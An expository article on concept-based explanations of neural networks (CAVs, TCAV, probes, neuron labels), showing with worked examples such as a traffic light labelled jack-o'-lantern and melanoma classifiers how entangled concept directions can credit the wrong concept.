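# Entangled concept contributions: when an explanation credits the wrong concept

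## What does a concept explanation claim, and what do people infer from it?

In explainable AI, a concept explanation accounts for a machine-learning model's output in terms of properties that a person can name, such as stripes, darkness or past tense. It gives each concept a number for how much that concept contributed to a prediction. Many older explanations of image classifiers are heat maps over the pixels, which show where the relevant part of a picture is but not what about it was relevant. Concept explanations describe the relevant property in ordinary words. Auditors use them to look for shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but are irrelevant to the task, such as a ruler beside a mole in a medical photograph. Concept explanations work only if the concepts they credit are the ones the model responds to.

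### The traffic light and the jack-o'-lantern

Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022), in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, give an example of how such an explanation can be used. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier that comes pretrained with the PyTorch software, labels a photograph of a traffic light at night "jack-o'-lantern". The explanation divides the prediction among several concepts and identifies darkness as relevant. The user then looks through images of the jack-o'-lantern class and finds that most have a dark background. Apparently the network has learned a spurious correlation between darkness and carved pumpkins, so the darkness of the street scene contributes to the wrong label.

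The published figure is a simplified schematic in which Leemann and colleagues gave the concepts "relatable names". An appendix to the paper reproduces the original explanation, which lists no concept named "darkness". The researchers had used the individual neurons of the network's last layer as concepts and described each one in words with SOLaCE, a method that Leemann, Rong and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Coherence Evaluation of Visual Concepts with Objects and Language* for attaching meanings to automatically discovered visual concepts. The description for the neuron at the top of the list for the wrong class was "candles, burning, flame, fire, fires". The researchers found that this neuron activates for very dark images and was highly active for the traffic light too.

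A concept contribution is the part of the output that an explanation assigns to one concept. For a last-layer neuron, it is the neuron's activation on the image times the weight that connects the neuron to the class. The class score is the sum of these products over all neurons, plus a constant. The last column below multiplies the two numbers published in the appendix.

| Class | Words attached to the neuron | Weight | Activation | Contribution |
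|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack-o'-lantern (predicted) | candles, burning, flame, fire, fires | 0.24 | 1.92 | 0.46 |
| Jack-o'-lantern (predicted) | batting helmet, patella, … | 0.14 | 1.68 | 0.24 |
| Jack-o'-lantern (predicted) | birds, flamingo, … october | 0.22 | 0.74 | 0.16 |
| Traffic light (true) | stoplight, traffic light, … | 0.28 | 1.04 | 0.29 |
| Traffic light (true) | candles, burning, flame, fire, fires | 0.15 | 1.92 | 0.29 |
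| Traffic light (true) | towers, buildings, … | 0.19 | 1.18 | 0.22 |

The "fire" neuron appears in both lists with the same activation, because the activation depends on the image and only the weight depends on the class. It raises both scores, but it raises the score of the wrong class, jack-o'-lantern, by 0.17 more. Over the listed entries jack-o'-lantern leads by 0.86 to 0.80, and without this neuron it would trail by 0.40 to 0.52. These entries are an excerpt from a layer of 2,048 neurons, so their sums do not reproduce the real prediction. They do show that the error is in the words used to describe the neuron, since the arithmetic is correct and the neuron did push towards the wrong class.

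A user who read only the label would have blamed fire. That would have seemed plausible, because a jack-o'-lantern has a candle inside it and a lit lamp at night looks a little like a flame. But it would have led the user toward the wrong fix, such as adding pictures of lamps that are not flames. If darkness is the cause, those pictures will do little, and the training set needs pumpkins in daylight.

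Even when the pictures that activate a neuron look alike to everyone, the label may name the wrong thing they have in common. SOLaCE also scores how meaningful a discovered concept is, and in a user study its scores agreed closely with people's sense of coherence. The fire neuron has a rating of 2.28, the highest in either list, but "fire" may still be the wrong label. "Darkness" may be wrong too. Photographs of candles and bonfires tend to be dark, so a neuron that activates on very dark pictures could be responding to darkness, flames or both, and looking at the pictures cannot settle which.

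### How a direction comes to stand for a concept

At each layer, a neural network turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding, which can be pictured as a point in a space with one axis for each number. A concept direction is a vector in that space that stands for one concept. The further an embedding lies along it, the more of the concept the input supposedly has. A single neuron is the special case in which the direction runs along one axis. To measure how much of a concept is present, *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) uses the cosine of the angle between the embedding and the concept vector, which can be positive, zero or negative, and mentions projection onto the vector as an alternative.

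*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known method for finding a direction, the concept activation vector (CAV). To find a CAV for stripes, an analyst collects photographs of striped things and a second set of random photographs, runs both sets through the network and records the embeddings at one chosen layer. A linear classifier then learns a flat boundary between the two sets of embeddings. The CAV is the vector perpendicular to that boundary, pointing to the striped side. For one class, Kim and colleagues used only 30 search-engine pictures per concept. The method doesn't require retraining the network, and the concept need not be one of the network's class labels.

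To find out whether stripes matter for the class "zebra", Kim and colleagues take a directional derivative. Let $f_l(x)$ be the embedding of input $x$ at layer $l$, let $h_{l,k}$ be the rest of the network up to the score for class $k$, and let $v_C^l$ be the CAV for concept $C$, scaled to length one. The sensitivity of the class score to the concept is

$$S_{C,k,l}(x)=\lim_{\epsilon\to 0}\frac{h_{l,k}(f_l(x)+\epsilon v_C^l)-h_{l,k}(f_l(x))}{\epsilon}=\nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x))\cdot v_C^l .$$

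This is the rate at which the zebra score changes as the embedding moves slightly in the "striped" direction. The TCAV score (for "testing with CAVs") is the share of the class's inputs $X_k$ for which the rate is positive:

$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{C,k,l}=\frac{1}{N_k}\sum_{x\in X_k}\mathbf{1}\left[S_{C,k,l}(x)>0\right],$$

where $N_k$ is the number of inputs in the class, and the term $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 if it does not.

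A TCAV score of 0.9 means that a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra score for nine in ten zebra pictures. The TCAV score doesn't depend on the size of the rise, so a concept with a tiny positive effect on every picture gets the maximum of 1. Contributions like those in the table measure how much one concept added to one prediction, not how often a small increase in the concept would raise the score across a whole class.

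Any set of pictures, even a random one, yields a CAV. To guard against this, Kim and colleagues train the CAV many times, typically 500, each time against a new set of random pictures, and reject the concept unless its scores differ significantly from 0.5. This test filters out meaningless CAVs, but it can miss a CAV that represents something other than its label. If the example photographs of fire are all dark, for instance, a "fire" CAV can track darkness in all 500 runs and still pass.

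Researchers use similar vectors with current language models. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a particularly simple way to compute a vector that represents a given word. Researchers ask the model to talk about the word, record its internal activations just before the reply begins, and subtract the average activations for other words.

In all these methods, a person picks the concept first and then looks for its direction. Other methods discover directions in the embedding space without labels, for instance by clustering embeddings, and a person or program names the results afterwards. Leemann and colleagues argue for discovery because labels can be prohibitively expensive and people usually don't know in advance which concepts a model will use. The jack-o'-lantern explanation used a discovered direction, and its error arose when the direction was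 named. A labelled concept has a name from the start, but the name fits the direction only if the examples and counterexamples differ in nothing else that the network encodes.

A reported concept may differ from the thing it is supposed to match. Leemann and colleagues use *component* for a true underlying factor that generated the data, such as a bird's wingspan, and *concept* for a direction that a method returns. Most of their paper is about whether the two coincide, which can be answered mathematically under certain assumptions. The wider literature uses terms less consistently. According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), researchers who study the internals of networks use "feature" for single neurons, directions and other internal units, whereas causal representation learning starts by assuming that true factors exist.

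### Represented, used, learned

A reader of the jack-o'-lantern explanation may infer that the network represents darkness, that its output depends on darkness, and that it learned this dependence from dark training pictures. People who accept one of these claims easily assume the next, but each needs its own evidence.

To show that a model **represents** a concept, researchers only need to predict the concept from the model's embeddings of new examples. They usually do this with a linear probe, a simple linear classifier much like the one behind a CAV. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes that a probe can do well by memorising word identities, so researchers compare it with a probe trained on random labels for the same words. If the random labels are just as easy to predict, the first probe's high accuracy is little evidence that the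 model represents the concept.

Being able to read a concept from a model's representations does not show that the output **depends** on the concept. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) demonstrated this with sentence encoders trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Some were trained on 69,652 pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Others, with the same architectures, were trained on equally many ordinary pairs. In one architecture, a probe read tense with 82.8% accuracy from the past-tense-only model and 82.9% from the ordinary one, where guessing gives 50%. Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word vectors that the models started from. When a model of the same type started from random vectors instead, probe accuracy for tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%, which is still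 above chance.

Evidence of dependence has to come from changing something and watching the output. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removes a property from the embedding and measures the effect on the model's main task. Later work has repeatedly found properties that are easy to read and make little difference:

- In networks trained on sequences of balanced brackets, *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports that nesting depth stays readable on unfamiliar inputs, yet removing the directions that a probe uses for it has almost no effect on behaviour.
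- *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested whether directions for "parent" categories control a model's word predictions. For the model Qwen3 14B the category was often reasonably readable, but the directions had only weak control.
- Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, took apart a probe for true and false statements with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites embeddings as many features of which few are active at once. The features most closely aligned with the probe need not be the ones that drive the model's behaviour.

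A TCAV score is better evidence of dependence than probe accuracy, because it measures how the output responds to a change along a direction. Concluding that "the output depends on fire" also requires assuming that the direction represents fire and nothing else, which the score does not test.

One can also intervene on the input instead of the embedding. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) collected real photographs that show a suspicious feature without the class object, such as a bird feeder with no hummingbird, and found that classifiers consistently labelled them as the class. The same approach would help with the traffic light. Testing dark scenes without flames and bright scenes with flames would separate the two interpretations of the neuron far better than examining the jack-o'-lantern class again.

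The belief that the model **learned** its dependence from a pattern in the training data is the hardest to support. Inspecting the class images, as in the jack-o'-lantern example, shows that the pattern was there to learn, but not that it caused the behaviour. Sometimes the training data can rule this belief out. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, audited a skin-cancer classifier for a microscope-lens artifact that appeared in none of its training images. Probes and CAVs still gave the artifact importance, because it occurred together with melanoma in the audit images. The classifier cannot have learned this shortcut. Its output might still shift when the lens appears, as it might for any unfamiliar object, but it would not have learned that dependence from a pattern in the training data.

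The most direct way to get evidence that a shortcut came from the data is to remove the pattern and retrain. Rane and colleagues did this with a network that identifies binge drinkers from brain scans with 60.0% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. Their analysis suggested that the network used sex as a shortcut. When they retrained it on a subsample in which sex no longer went with drinking, accuracy dropped to 53.3%, which is consistent with a shortcut that came from the data. But the balanced subsample is also smaller, which could itself lower accuracy, so this test needs a comparison with an equally small unbalanced subsample, like the control Ravichander and colleagues used.

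Tracing a model's behaviour back to individual training examples takes less compute than retraining it. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and Jaburi, 2026) estimates which training examples push a language model along a given concept direction. *Concept-TRAK* (2025) does something similar for image generators, for example by finding the training images that enable a model to draw Pikachu. Both methods start from a representation of the concept. If a direction for "fire" also encodes darkness, the search will probably return night scenes as well as flames, and the user will take them all to be the source of the model's concept of fire.

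*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that a better method of analysis could not guarantee these inferences for an arbitrary trained model. Post-hoc explanations may succeed in a given case, but ordinary training rewards only prediction and does not tie the output to variables that an explanation could use. On this view, the guarantee has to come from how the model is built.

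### Entanglement

A direction or score is entangled when it carries another concept besides the one on its label. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) point out in *Explaining Explainability* that analysts name a CAV after its probe dataset, the labelled examples used to find it, and so assume that the name describes it completely and accurately. A CAV named "striped" may encode both striped and red.

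Their formal definition compares two concepts, $c_1$ and $c_2$. Let $v_{c_1}$ be the CAV for $c_1$, and let $A^+_{c_2}$ and $A^-_{c_2}$ be the embeddings, at the same layer, of examples with and without $c_2$. The CAV for $c_1$ is entangled with $c_2$ if and only if

$$a^+\cdot v_{c_1} > a^-\cdot v_{c_1}\quad\text{for all } a^+\in A^+_{c_2},\; a^-\in A^-_{c_2}.$$

In the running example, a "fire" CAV is entangled with darkness if every dark picture lies further along it than every bright picture. The fire CAV can be entangled with darkness without the darkness CAV being entangled with fire.

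The word "every" is an idealisation. Nicolson and colleagues note that the classifiers behind CAVs typically reach 80 to 95% accuracy, so a CAV seldom separates even its own concept's examples perfectly. In language models the overlap can be large. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) found that many words in passages labelled as joyful score no higher on a "joy" vector than words from other passages, and that no single threshold divides the two groups. In practice, entanglement comes in degrees, and a CAV that ranks most dark pictures above most bright ones can mislead a user nearly as much as one that meets the strict condition.

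The definition also depends on the examples of the second concept. Suppose that every dark picture in the probe dataset contains a flame and no bright picture does. Then a fire CAV with no darkness component still satisfies the condition, because the flames in the dark pictures place them far along it. We therefore can't tell from the inequality alone whether the CAV encodes both concepts or the concepts just occur together in the pictures.

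Overlap between directions is not always a defect. Kim and colleagues observed that related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often give CAVs that are far from perpendicular. They called this natural and proposed using it by training a CAV on one concept directly against the other. Since both concepts are kinds of hair, it would be odd for a network to encode them as wholly unrelated. Overlap causes harm when a user assumes that a direction represents only the concept it is named after. If the direction for fire overlaps with the one for darkness, the TCAV score for fire includes the network's sensitivity to darkness, and the user cannot tell this from the score alone.

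## How does one concept get credit that belongs to another?

Leemann and colleagues describe entanglement with matrices, which makes it possible to calculate how much credit goes to the wrong concept. Suppose that $K$ true components generated each image, and let the vector $z$ hold the amount of each one. For the traffic light, $z$ might hold two numbers, the amount of darkness and the amount of fire. The simplest useful assumption is that each component adds its own fixed vector to the embedding $e$, in proportion to its amount:

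$$e = Dz .$$

Column $k$ of the matrix $D$ is the vector that component $k$ adds. A method that finds $K$ concept directions stacks them as the rows of a matrix $M$. The inner product of each row with the embedding gives the amount of one reported concept, so the reported concepts are

$$c = Me = MDz .$$

The product $MD$ shows how much of each component goes into each reported concept. If it is diagonal, every reported concept is one true component times a constant, and the credit can be right. The order of the concepts may also differ from that of the components, since discovering concepts without labels doesn't determine their order. Leemann and colleagues write the condition as $Me = PSz$, where $P$ reorders the components and $S$ rescales them. Any other non-zero entry in $MD$ means a reported concept contains some of a second component.

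The condition also requires $D$ to have full rank, meaning no component's vector is a combination of the others. If darkness and fire added the same vector, a dark picture and an equally fiery one would have the same embedding, so no choice of $M$ could separate them.

### A correct total from a wrong split

Suppose that a network computes its jack-o'-lantern score as 2 × darkness + 0 × fire, so that it ignores fire completely. A method then reports two concepts that mix the components:

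$$\begin{pmatrix} c_{\text{dark}}\\ c_{\text{fire}}\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5\\0.5&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} z_{\text{dark}}\\ z_{\text{fire}}\end{pmatrix}.$$

Reported darkness is true darkness plus half the true fire, and reported fire is true fire plus half the true darkness. To explain the score, the method needs weights $a$ and $b$ that reproduce it from the reported concepts on every image:

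$$a\,(z_{\text{dark}}+0.5\,z_{\text{fire}})+b\,(0.5\,z_{\text{dark}}+z_{\text{fire}})=2\,z_{\text{dark}} .$$

Matching the coefficients gives $a+0.5b=2$ and $0.5a+b=0$, so $a=8/3$ and $b=-4/3$. A concept's contribution is its weight times its reported amount. In the table below, a component's amount is 1 if the image contains it and 0 if not.

| Image | Reported darkness | Reported fire | Contribution of darkness | Contribution of fire | Total |
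|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark, no fire | 1 | 0.5 | 2.67 | −0.67 | 2 |
| Dark, with fire | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| Bright, with fire | 0.5 | 1 | 1.33 | −1.33 | 0 |

The true contributions of darkness to the three images' scores are 2, 2 and 0, and fire contributes nothing to any of them. But on the dark image without fire, fire appears to count against the class. Adding a flame to that image changes neither its darkness nor its score, but the reported contribution of darkness rises from 2.67 to 4. On the bright image, darkness gets a credit of 1.33 although the image isn't dark. A user could easily make up an explanation for the negative numbers, for instance that flames light up a scene and make it look less like a pumpkin at night.

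Every row adds up to the true score, and it would do so with any other invertible mixture. If $u$ holds the true weights, here 2 and 0, then the weights on the reported concepts are $u^\top (MD)^{-1}$, and the contributions sum to

$$u^\top (MD)^{-1}\,MD\,z = u^\top z .$$

The mixing cancels, so an analyst who checks that the contributions add up to the output will accept every invertible mixture, including the one in the table. The analyst can detect a missing concept this way, because the remaining concepts may not be able to reproduce the output without it, but not a partial swap of credit between two concepts.

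A more general test of the same kind can also miss mixed concepts. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) proposes a completeness score, which measures how much of a network's accuracy above chance remains when only the concept amounts are available. In the paper's example, a model computes the exclusive-or of several independent yes-or-no concepts. The score is 1 with all the concepts and 0 with one left out, because the others give no information about the answer. But the score allows any mapping from the concept amounts back to the embedding, and such a mapping can learn to undo a mixture. Yeh and colleagues add separate terms to their training objective to make the concepts coherent and different from one another.

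Attributions that add up can also mislead when the features are right. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods whose attributions sum to the output minus its average over a set of baseline examples, and which treat each feature separately when the model does. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two widely used methods, have both properties. For reasonably flexible models, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a user of such a method cannot in general predict better than by guessing whether increasing a feature would raise the output. Linear models are an exception. The score in the table is linear in darkness and fire, so a method with the true components would have split it correctly, and the whole error comes from mixing. In a deep network, a user may face both mixing and the limit these theorems describe.

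### A TCAV score of 1.0 for a concept the network ignores

The TCAV score has no total to check, and a little mixing can take it to its maximum. Keep the same network and let the fire CAV be the true fire direction plus half the darkness direction, where both directions are columns of $D$:

$$v = d_{\text{fire}} + 0.5\,d_{\text{dark}} .$$

A step along the true fire direction leaves the jack-o'-lantern score unchanged, and a step along the darkness direction raises it at a rate of 2. The derivative along $v$ is therefore $0 + 0.5\times 2 = +1$. Because the score is linear, this derivative is the same for every input, and the share of inputs with a positive derivative is 1.0. Kim and colleagues scale their CAVs to length one, which changes the size of the derivative but not its sign.

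The amount of darkness in the CAV hardly matters, because the TCAV score counts the signs of the derivatives and not their sizes. If the CAV contains one hundredth of the darkness direction instead of half, the derivative drops to 0.02 but the score remains 1.0. With minus one hundredth, the score is 0. A small trace of a concept that affects the output can therefore determine the score of a concept that doesn't. A pure fire direction would have a derivative of exactly zero, which the formula counts as not positive. In real networks, noise makes some derivatives positive and others negative, and analysts read a score near 0.5 as no influence.

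If the true darkness and fire directions are perpendicular and have length one, then $v$ is the vector used to measure fire in the table. The same mixed vector therefore gives fire a negative contribution on every image and a perfect positive TCAV score, although fire's true effect is zero. The weight of −4/3 is how much the score changes when reported fire rises by one and reported darkness stays the same, which is possible only if true darkness falls. TCAV instead uses a step along the fire vector alone, which increases true darkness.

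### Reading a concept and moving along it

These methods use a CAV both to measure how much of a concept an input has and as the direction for the small step that tests the output. The best vector for one use is often a poor choice for the other. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) drew this distinction for brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. An "extraction filter" is a set of weights that recovers a signal from the measurement channels, and an "activation pattern" is the way the signal shows up across those channels. For neural networks, the corresponding terms are decoding direction and encoding direction. The rows of $M$ are decoding directions, and the columns of $D$ are encoding directions.

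In the simplest example from Haufe and colleagues, one channel records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and a second channel records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal exactly. The channels' weights are therefore 1 and −1, which are equally large even though the second channel contains none of the signal. A surgeon who assumed that large weights show where a brain function is located could cut in the wrong place.

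The same arithmetic applies to a network in which neuron 1's activation is darkness + fire and neuron 2's is darkness. Let the class score again be 2 × darkness, which is twice neuron 2's activation. Either of the following vectors could reasonably be labeled "fire".

| Vector | Reading on a dark image without fire (correct: 0) | Change in the score per step (correct: 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding direction (1, −1) | 0 | −2 |
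| Encoding direction (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |

The vector (1, −1) reads fire perfectly, and darkness doesn't affect the reading. But a step along it also lowers neuron 2, as a brighter picture would, so fire seems to count against the class. Nicolson and colleagues define entanglement by comparing readings, so this vector would pass as free of darkness under their definition and still give a false sensitivity. The encoding direction gives the right sensitivity, but an analyst who used it to look for fire would detect fire in every dark picture.

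Classifiers depart from the encoding direction for a good reason, which is to cancel noise. In another example, Haufe and colleagues simulated two classes that differ only in channel 1. That channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the class label, and channel 2 has a correlation of just 0.04. The best linear classifier nevertheless gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1 and raises the correlation to 0.92. The noise in the two channels is correlated, so channel 2 helps to subtract it. For a single concept, multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the data turns them back into an encoding direction:

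$$a \propto \Sigma_x w .$$

With the simulated numbers, $w=(1,2)$ and the entry for channel 2 becomes $-0.30\times 1+0.15\times 2=0$, so the result correctly points along channel 1 alone.

A CAV is a set of classifier weights, so it has the same problem. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, built a two-dimensional model whose output could not depend on a concept, because the concept's direction was perpendicular to the model's weights. They then rotated the direction of unrelated noise in the data. The sensitivity they measured with an ordinary CAV changed with the angle of the noise, although the model stayed the same and its true sensitivity was zero. A CAV also depends on the units of the features. When they multiplied the axis that carried the concept by 1,000, the classifier needed only a tiny weight on that axis, and the CAV turned away from it. Normalising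 the features would prevent this, but Pahde and colleagues say that analysts commonly skip that step.

High accuracy does not show which direction is the right one. In a study of how models handle an instruction hierarchy, *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) compares three standard ways to find a direction: the difference between the two class means, a version corrected for the data's covariance, and logistic regression. All three separate the classes cleanly. Yet the difference of means has an average absolute cosine of only 0.022 with the corrected version and 0.069 with logistic regression, where 1 would mean the same line and 0 a right angle. Haufe and colleagues would predict some of this disagreement, because a difference of means estimates an encoding direction and the other two methods produce decoding directions. But those two also differ from each other, with an average cosine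 of only 0.296. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) makes the same point about image encoders, that a classifier may separate the values of a concept even if no consistent direction changes it. That study defines the direction using pairs of inputs that differ only in the concept, which is close to the idea of an encoding direction.

A concept contribution needs both vectors. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, build it as a product of two factors. For a class score with weights $w$, an encoding direction $s_k$ and a decoding direction $m_k$, the basic form is

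$$\text{contribution}_k=(w\cdot s_k)\,(m_k\cdot e).$$

The first factor is the concept's effect on the class, and the second is the amount of the concept in the input. In the two-neuron network, their product is 0 for fire and 2 × darkness for darkness, as it should be.

But having both vectors does not correct a wrong set of concepts. When a method reports as many concepts as the embedding has dimensions, the encoding directions are the columns of $M^{-1}$, so any mixing in $M$ carries over to them. For the mixed concepts in the first table, the encoding direction of "fire" is −0.67 of darkness and 1.33 of fire, instead of fire alone. Haufe and colleagues note that the activation patterns are only as correct as the decomposition behind them.

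### Where the mixing comes from

**The probe dataset.** Suppose that 90% of the fire pictures in a probe dataset are dark, and 40% of the pictures without fire. An analyst computes the fire direction as the difference between the average embeddings of the two groups. Every component that is more common in one group stays in the difference, so the result is

$$d_{\text{fire}}+(0.9-0.4)\,d_{\text{dark}} ,$$

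which is exactly the CAV that gave an ignored concept a TCAV score of 1.0. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) warns of the same effect when analysts look for a shortcut. If the labels for the shortcut correlate with concepts that belong to the task, the vector points along a blend of both. The study therefore advises training the CAV on examples from a single class.

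A classifier can avoid blending fire with darkness if fire is easy to read from the embedding. If the reading is noisy, darkness is useful extra evidence, so the classifier gives it weight. In some domains, better sampling can do little to prevent this. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Decodability* that many words occur almost exclusively as one grammatical category, so a probe for the category may be detecting the word instead.

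An explanation that mixes concepts in this way is false as a statement about the network, because the association is in the images the analyst chose. Rane and colleagues audited the skin-cancer classifier whose training images never showed a microscope lens. They kept the network fixed and raised the correlation between the lens and melanoma in the audit images from 0.30 to 0.94. The share of importance that a linear probe assigned to the lens also rose, to as much as 12% of the total over nine artifacts and nine diagnoses.

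The method used to find concept directions can return the wrong ones even when the network keeps two concepts apart and the probe dataset is balanced. In the two-neuron network, the rows that read darkness and fire correctly are (0, 1) and (1, −1), which are not perpendicular. A method that requires perpendicular directions cannot return both, so at least one of its directions must mix the two concepts. Using a decoding direction as the step that tests the output is also an error of method. The resulting explanations are also false, and the totals don't reveal the error.

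A network can also merge two concepts itself. Suppose that darkness and fire add the same vector to the embedding, and that the score is 2 × (darkness + fire). A TCAV score of 1.0 is then correct for both concepts, because more of either one raises the network's score. The explanation goes wrong only when it divides the credit between them or names just one. For a dark street with no flame, "fire contributed 2" is false about the street, but it correctly describes the network's response, which is the same as it would be to a flame. "Dark or fiery" would be an accurate label. No better method could separate the two concepts at that layer, so a developer who wants the network to treat them differently has to change the network.

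One mixed neuron is weak evidence of such a merger. Neuron 1 in the small network responds equally to darkness and fire, but the two can be separated using neuron 2. Similarly, the "fire" neuron behind the jack-o'-lantern error may respond to both while the other 2,047 neurons in its layer preserve the difference. Overlapping directions are also weak evidence. The small network's encoding directions, (1, 1) and (1, 0), have a cosine of 0.71, yet both concepts can be read without error.

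It is often hard to tell whether the entanglement comes from the network or from the probe images. Nicolson and colleagues found that CAVs for mutually exclusive colours tend to point in opposing directions, so that a "red" CAV also encodes "not blue" and "not green". They attribute this to the network having learned that an object has only one colour. If they are right, the CAV accurately reflects how the network represents red. But the objects in the probe images also have only one colour, so a classifier could pick up the opposition from those images, and the angle between the CAVs does not show which explanation is correct.

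A better way to check whether a network has merged darkness and fire is to train a classifier on the layer's embeddings to tell dark scenes without flames from flames in daylight. If the network has merged the two concepts completely, as in the example above, these pictures have the same embeddings and the classifier can only guess. If the classifier succeeds on new pictures, the layer still contains the difference, and when an explanation confuses fire with darkness, the error comes from its probe dataset or its method.

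## Have explanations credited the wrong concept where the truth was known?

Researchers can show that an explanation has credited the wrong concept only if they know which concepts the model uses, and they seldom know this for a network trained on photographs. Nicolson and colleagues therefore generated their own images, in a dataset called Elements. Each image contains four objects, each with a colour, a shape and a texture. A network has to report whether the image contains, for example, a striped triangle or a solid red square. Each possible combination of two or three properties is a separate class, so an image usually belongs to several classes at once.

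### Red triangles

Nicolson and colleagues trained networks of the same design on three versions of the dataset, which differ only in how red and triangle are associated. They then compared the CAVs for the two concepts.

| Version | Rule for red and triangle | Cosine similarity between the red and triangle CAVs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every combination of colour, shape and texture is equally likely | No positive association |
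| 2 | Only triangles can be red, but triangles can also be green or blue | Small and positive |
| 3 | Every triangle is red, and nothing else is | Close to that between two CAVs for the same concept |

The class "striped triangles" depends on texture and shape, not colour. In version 1, only stripes and triangle had high TCAV scores for this class across several layers. In version 2, red also had a high score. Nicolson and colleagues call the score for red misleading. The network misclassified none of the 2,374 test images (out of 5,000) that contained a striped triangle, so they infer that it probably does not use red.

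The perfect record shows only that the network does not require red, since a network that did would have missed the green and blue striped triangles. Red could still add to the score, because every red object in version 2 is a triangle, which makes red good evidence for the class. Suppose the network gives an object 2 points for being a triangle, 2 for stripes and 1 for red, and labels it a striped triangle if the total is above 3.5. Green striped triangles get 4 and red ones get 5, while a solid red triangle gets 3 and a striped green square gets 2. The network makes no mistakes, yet red raises the score, so a high TCAV score for red would be correct.

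The same rule would also classify version 1 without error, since a striped red square gets only 3 points. But training on version 1 discourages any weight on red, because that weight moves the scores of striped red squares closer to the threshold. Version 2 has no striped red squares, so training on it doesn't discourage the weight in this way.

Nicolson and colleagues also argue that, because every combination of concepts has its own class, an accurate network must represent the concepts separably. They take this to determine how each concept influences the predictions. But a network can represent a concept without using it, so separability does not determine how much weight red has in the output for "striped triangles".

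Their explanation of the high score may still be right, because of the way they made the probe images. Each positive example for red contains four red objects, with shapes and textures that occur in the dataset. In version 2 those objects can only be triangles, so the red CAV would point partly towards "triangle" even if the network kept the two concepts apart. Red would then get a high TCAV score whether or not the network used it. So the experiment shows that the score cannot distinguish the two cases, which is a weaker result than proving that it credited the wrong concept. In version 3 the positive examples for both red and triangle are pictures of four red triangles, so the two CAVs had to be almost identical whatever the network had learned.

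For version 2, an analyst could settle the question by turning a green striped triangle red and checking whether the class score rises. Both images could occur in the training data, so the network would not be reacting to something unfamiliar. The generator needs only 0.004 seconds per image.

In Elements, TCAV results also conflicted between layers. For the class "solid red squares", the TCAV score for the concept "cross" indicated a positive influence at one layer and a negative influence at the next, although shape CAVs were over 93% accurate at every layer tested. An analyst who tests a single layer would miss such a conflict. Nicolson and colleagues used a consistency score to measure how often this happens. The score is 1 if the direction of influence is the same at all layers and 0 if the layers are evenly split. In the simple version of Elements, 158 of 690 combinations of concept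 and class scored below 0.5, as did 13 of 96 in a ResNet-50 trained on the ImageNet photographs.

### The choice of counterexamples

The same problem with probe images occurs in photographs. On ImageNet, Nicolson and colleagues found that the CAVs most similar to the one for "sidewalk" were those for "bicycle", "road" and "hedge". Many of the hedge pictures showed hedges beside a road or path.

Their main real-world case is diagnosing melanoma, a skin cancer. They further trained an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 to recognise melanoma in skin images, where it reached an AUC of 0.91. (AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.) They made CAVs for twelve clinical concepts that experts had labelled, such as regular and irregular vascular structures, and for three possible confounders: rulers, dark corners and dark borders. Each concept had 70 example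 images.

The classifiers behind the clinical CAVs were only 50 to 65% accurate with random skin images as counterexamples. When Nicolson and colleagues instead used images that experts had labelled as lacking the feature altogether, accuracy rose to between 60 and 75%, still well below the 80 to 90% for the confounders.

The new CAVs had a different fault. Regular and irregular vascular structures are opposites, so their CAVs should point in different directions. But the CAV for regular structures had a cosine similarity of 0.11 with the CAV for irregular ones, and zero or negative similarity with every other concept. This pattern disappeared with random counterexamples. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the two CAVs were similar because the concepts shared a set of counterexamples.

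A small calculation supports them. Let $v$ be the change in the average embedding when blood vessels are visible, and let $r$ be the further change when they are regular, with $-r$ for irregular ones. Measured against images without vessels, the two differences of means are

$$v+r \quad\text{and}\quad v-r .$$

Both CAVs contain $v$. If $v$ and $r$ are perpendicular, the cosine between the two CAVs is $(|v|^2-|r|^2)/(|v|^2+|r|^2)$, which equals 0.11 when $|v|^2$ is 1.25 times $|r|^2$. If half of the counterexamples instead show vessels, regular and irregular in equal numbers, the shared part shrinks to $v/2$ and the cosine drops to −0.52. The clinical images may not match these numbers, but the example shows that changing only the counterexamples can turn a positive cosine negative. A CAV trained against images without vessels captures the presence of vessels as well as their regularity. An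 analyst interested only in regularity should train the CAV on regular vessels against irregular ones, as Kim and colleagues suggest for related concepts.

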